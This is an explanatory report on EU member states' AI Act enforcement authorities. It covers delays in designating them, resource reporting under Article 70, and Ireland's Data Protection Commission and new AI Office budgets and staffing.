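The closest documented parallel to the AI Act is the Deforestation Regulation, which keeps goods linked to forest loss off the EU market. It also required states to designate authorities and notify the Commission, by 30 December 2023. The Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland in November 2026, almost three years after that deadline, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). With the same delay, the Commission would send the first AI Act letters in June 2028, whereas at the pace of the Spanish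 case it would have sent them in February 2026.

In the deforestation cases, the Commission sent Bulgaria a letter even though the country had designated authorities for every commodity except rubber. On that reasoning, Denmark's partial coverage of the AI Act would also count as a failure. The Commission complained that Greece, Malta and Poland had failed to designate authorities, to notify it of them, or both. A state with a complete national law could therefore still face a case if it never notified the Commission.

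In April 2026, eight months after the AI Act deadline, the Commission's page still only warned of infringement proceedings. The Future of Life Institute's June tracker and Cabas Arráiz's September survey mention no case over AI Act authorities, though neither was designed to track infringements. Readers can use the Commission's public register of infringement decisions to check whether a particular state has received a letter, since the press releases cover only key decisions.

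## Staffing and paying for the authorities

The AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities "adequate" resources but leaves the amount to the government. Small states may find this harder, because much of the work is the same whatever the population. Malta, like Germany, has to answer the Commission, take complaints, vet assessment organisations and provide a regulatory sandbox.

The smallest workable team costs Malta much more per inhabitant than Germany. Article 70 lists about seven fields of expertise. If every state hired one specialist per field, Germany would have 0.08 specialists per million inhabitants, Ireland 1.3 and Malta 12.2. The law does not require seven people, since one person can cover two fields, and Germany will need far more than seven because it has more companies to supervise.

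Small states also have fewer specialists to hire. Parisini and Dervishaj point out that the work requires technical, legal and market surveillance skills, so an authority needs either people with all three, who are rare, or a balanced team. They also warn that public bodies may compete for money, which is a greater risk where a dozen regulators share the work. Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives governments more time to recruit.

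### The resource reports

Article 70, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, required governments to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025. It requires a public list of contact points but does not require anyone to publish these reports.

Even published reports might be hard to compare. In its letter of June 2025, the European Commission asked detailed questions about legal powers and conflicts of interest, but it covered the resource report in a single sentence of the annex. The Commission gave no template and did not define an AI Act post, so one government could count a telecoms inspector who spends a day a week on AI as a full post, while another could count a similar inspector as a fifth of one.

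Without the report, an outsider may be able to find an authority's total cost, but not how many of its staff work on the AI Act or whether the government thinks that is enough. The next reports are due by 2 August 2027.

Other documents can provide part of the answer, but their figures measure different things. The financial statement attached to a bill gives an estimate or a request, while a budget law gives the amount approved. Only a staff count, usually in an annual report, shows how many posts an authority has filled. Public registers and freedom of information requests can also help. Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs registered the Commission's letter as a public document, so its register is a sensible place to look for a reply.

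### What Ireland asked for and got

In June 2025, about six weeks before the deadline, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), one of the country's AI Act authorities, said that it needed more money for its new tasks, including AI Act oversight (Kroet, 2025, *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*). Ireland is not a typical example, because the DPC is also the lead EU privacy regulator for many of the world's largest technology companies.

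The DPC then made its request for the 2026 budget in July. TheStory.ie's *DPC looked for extra €10 million in funding* (2025) describes the request using records released under freedom of information law. The table combines those figures with what an official said in May 2026 about the new AI Office of Ireland.

| Item | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| DPC staff, 2025 | 280 | Filled posts, all duties |
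| DPC annual spending | €29.4 million | Spending, all duties |
| DPC recruitment in 2025 | 78 people | Plan |
| DPC annual spending for 2026 | €39.8 million | Request |
| DPC budget increase for 2026 | €3 million | Announced by the government |
| AI Office staff, May 2026 | "Skeleton staff" | In place, no number given |

None of these figures is a count of AI Act posts. The DPC has 280 staff, or 52 per million people in Ireland, but that ratio mostly reflects its privacy work on multinational companies. Comparing it with an AI team in Latvia or Slovenia would be misleading.

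The DPC asked for about €10.4 million more, and the government announced an increase of €3 million, or 29% of the request. The DPC spends about €105,000 a year per member of staff, including overheads. At that rate, the increase would pay for about 29 more people, compared with about 99 under the full request. The extra staff would also have to handle new EU rules on political advertising and on complaints.

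In its submission, the DPC compared itself with the European Commission, which had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers*, 2025). The comparison is selective because the Digital Services Act team works for the whole Union. But the DPC's work also reaches well beyond Ireland, so the country's population is a poor guide to how many staff the DPC needs.

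The DPC said that Ireland's public expenditure department had made it pause recruitment for four to six weeks, and that it could otherwise have hired more people that year. An authority can therefore have fewer staff than its approved budget would pay for.

The DPC does have relevant experience. Dale Sunderland, one of its commissioners, told a conference in May 2026 that it had dealt with 180 AI products and services over four years, and that AI featured in a quarter of the matters before its supervision team. Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026) also reports his warning that privacy law remained the DPC's top priority and that it needed staff and technical expertise. Existing regulators know the field, but their older duties compete with AI Act work for the same staff.

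### The AI Office's budget and workload

The phrase "skeleton staff" in the table comes from Jean Carberry, an enterprise department official, who used it at the same conference. At the time, the AI Office had no chief executive and no law establishing it. It has had both since July 2026, but its funding is harder to trace. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) announced a total of €1.3 billion for 2026, but that sum also covers tourism and business support, so it does not show the Office's share.

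The October 2026 budget included money for the Office to promote AI literacy and adoption, according to *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption* (Kitson, 2026), but the article gives no amount. Such funding does not necessarily pay for specialists whom regulators can borrow, although the detailed budget may divide the money differently.

The Office has plenty of other work. In their briefing on the bill, which became law unchanged, Lynch and Davis list several tasks besides coordination:

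- keeping a register of prohibited practices and serious incidents
- setting up at least one regulatory sandbox
- nominating the independent adjudicators who decide on fines
- advising the minister

Ireland's AI Office needs the enterprise minister's approval and the public expenditure minister's consent for the number of staff it hires, but it can pay outside consultants from its own funds. Ireland's state auditor will audit its accounts, and its chief executive must answer to parliament's Public Accounts Committee on how efficiently it uses its resources. The first accounts should therefore give outsiders a better view of its spending.

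The sectoral regulators also have legal costs. A regulator must sign a contract with the adjudicator for each case, on terms that the minister sets. It must then apply to the High Court to confirm the decision, even if the company does not appeal. For a small regulator with one AI case a year, this legal work could cost more than the technical investigation. The Central Bank of Ireland avoids this procedure because it uses its existing sanctions system.

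### Views on capacity

The Irish parliament's AI committee also called for the AI Office to have enough resources and technical experts in its first interim report, published in December 2025, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, surveyed the nine public bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act. According to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*, seven replied that they had received no extra funding since the government identified them in late 2024. Some had heard that none was planned. The Data Protection Commission and the electoral commission did not reply.

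Most of these bodies do not enforce the AI Act, so the survey is only indirect evidence about those that do. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does enforce it and was among the seven. Its answer was about its role in protecting rights, so it does not rule out later funding for enforcement.

The campaign group believes that only the DPC, among the nine, has the necessary AI expertise. It also argues, in Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’*, that the enforcement authorities need expertise in fundamental rights, and that the DPC was the only one identified at the time with a mandate covering those rights. A product safety regulator, for example, may have little experience of judging discrimination.

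The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, one of the nine, asked parliament in May 2026 to make sure all nine had proper resources, according to Irish Legal News' *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law*.

Business groups talk more about their own skills shortages. Kitson cites a Digital Business Ireland survey in which 68% of companies named a lack of skills and training as a key barrier to adopting AI. Regulators recruit from the same workforce, so the survey supports the concern about hiring. The budget put €150 million into AI skills and training for workers, which could eventually help both companies and regulators.

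Most of these warnings come from bodies that want more money or from campaigners who want stricter enforcement. The warnings are consistent, but they are predictions, because the high-risk rules that will test the authorities do not yet apply.

### Sharing experts and investigations

Regulators already have some ways to cooperate. At EU level, market surveillance authorities discuss common problems and particular sectors in the Administrative Cooperation Group. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, describes taking part in it as European Data Protection Supervisor. In Ireland, John Evans of Coimisiún na Meán told the May conference that regulators could build on their existing Digital Regulators Group and on agreements between pairs of authorities. Such groups can help regulators interpret the rules consistently, but they do not supply engineers to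 examine suspect systems.

The AI Office of Ireland is supposed to help the regulators by finding experts for them. Its tasks also include supporting joint investigations, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). On 21 July 2026, Ireland's president signed the law that sets these tasks. How much the Office can help depends on whom it hires. It may also make cooperation agreements with similar bodies abroad, which could let two small states divide work that neither can staff alone.

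Under the AI Act, a state can also call on a scientific panel of independent experts, possibly for a fee, and EU testing support structures are meant to give national authorities technical advice. Either could spare a small state from hiring for a rare problem, but the state would still need permanent staff.

The Commission also has limited capacity. Its AI evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, days before the Commission gained new powers over the most advanced models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit is only part of the EU's AI Office, but it has few staff to take on technical work for 27 states.

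The European Data Protection Supervisor is a closer model for a small administration because it is also a privacy regulator that took on AI Act work, as the supervisor of the EU's own institutions. After the European Parliament helped it obtain the money, it set up a separate AI unit by moving officers from other teams and hiring new ones. It is also running a pilot sandbox, partly to find out whether its current staff and technology are enough for a full one. Small states could run a similar trial before their own sandboxes are due in August 2027.
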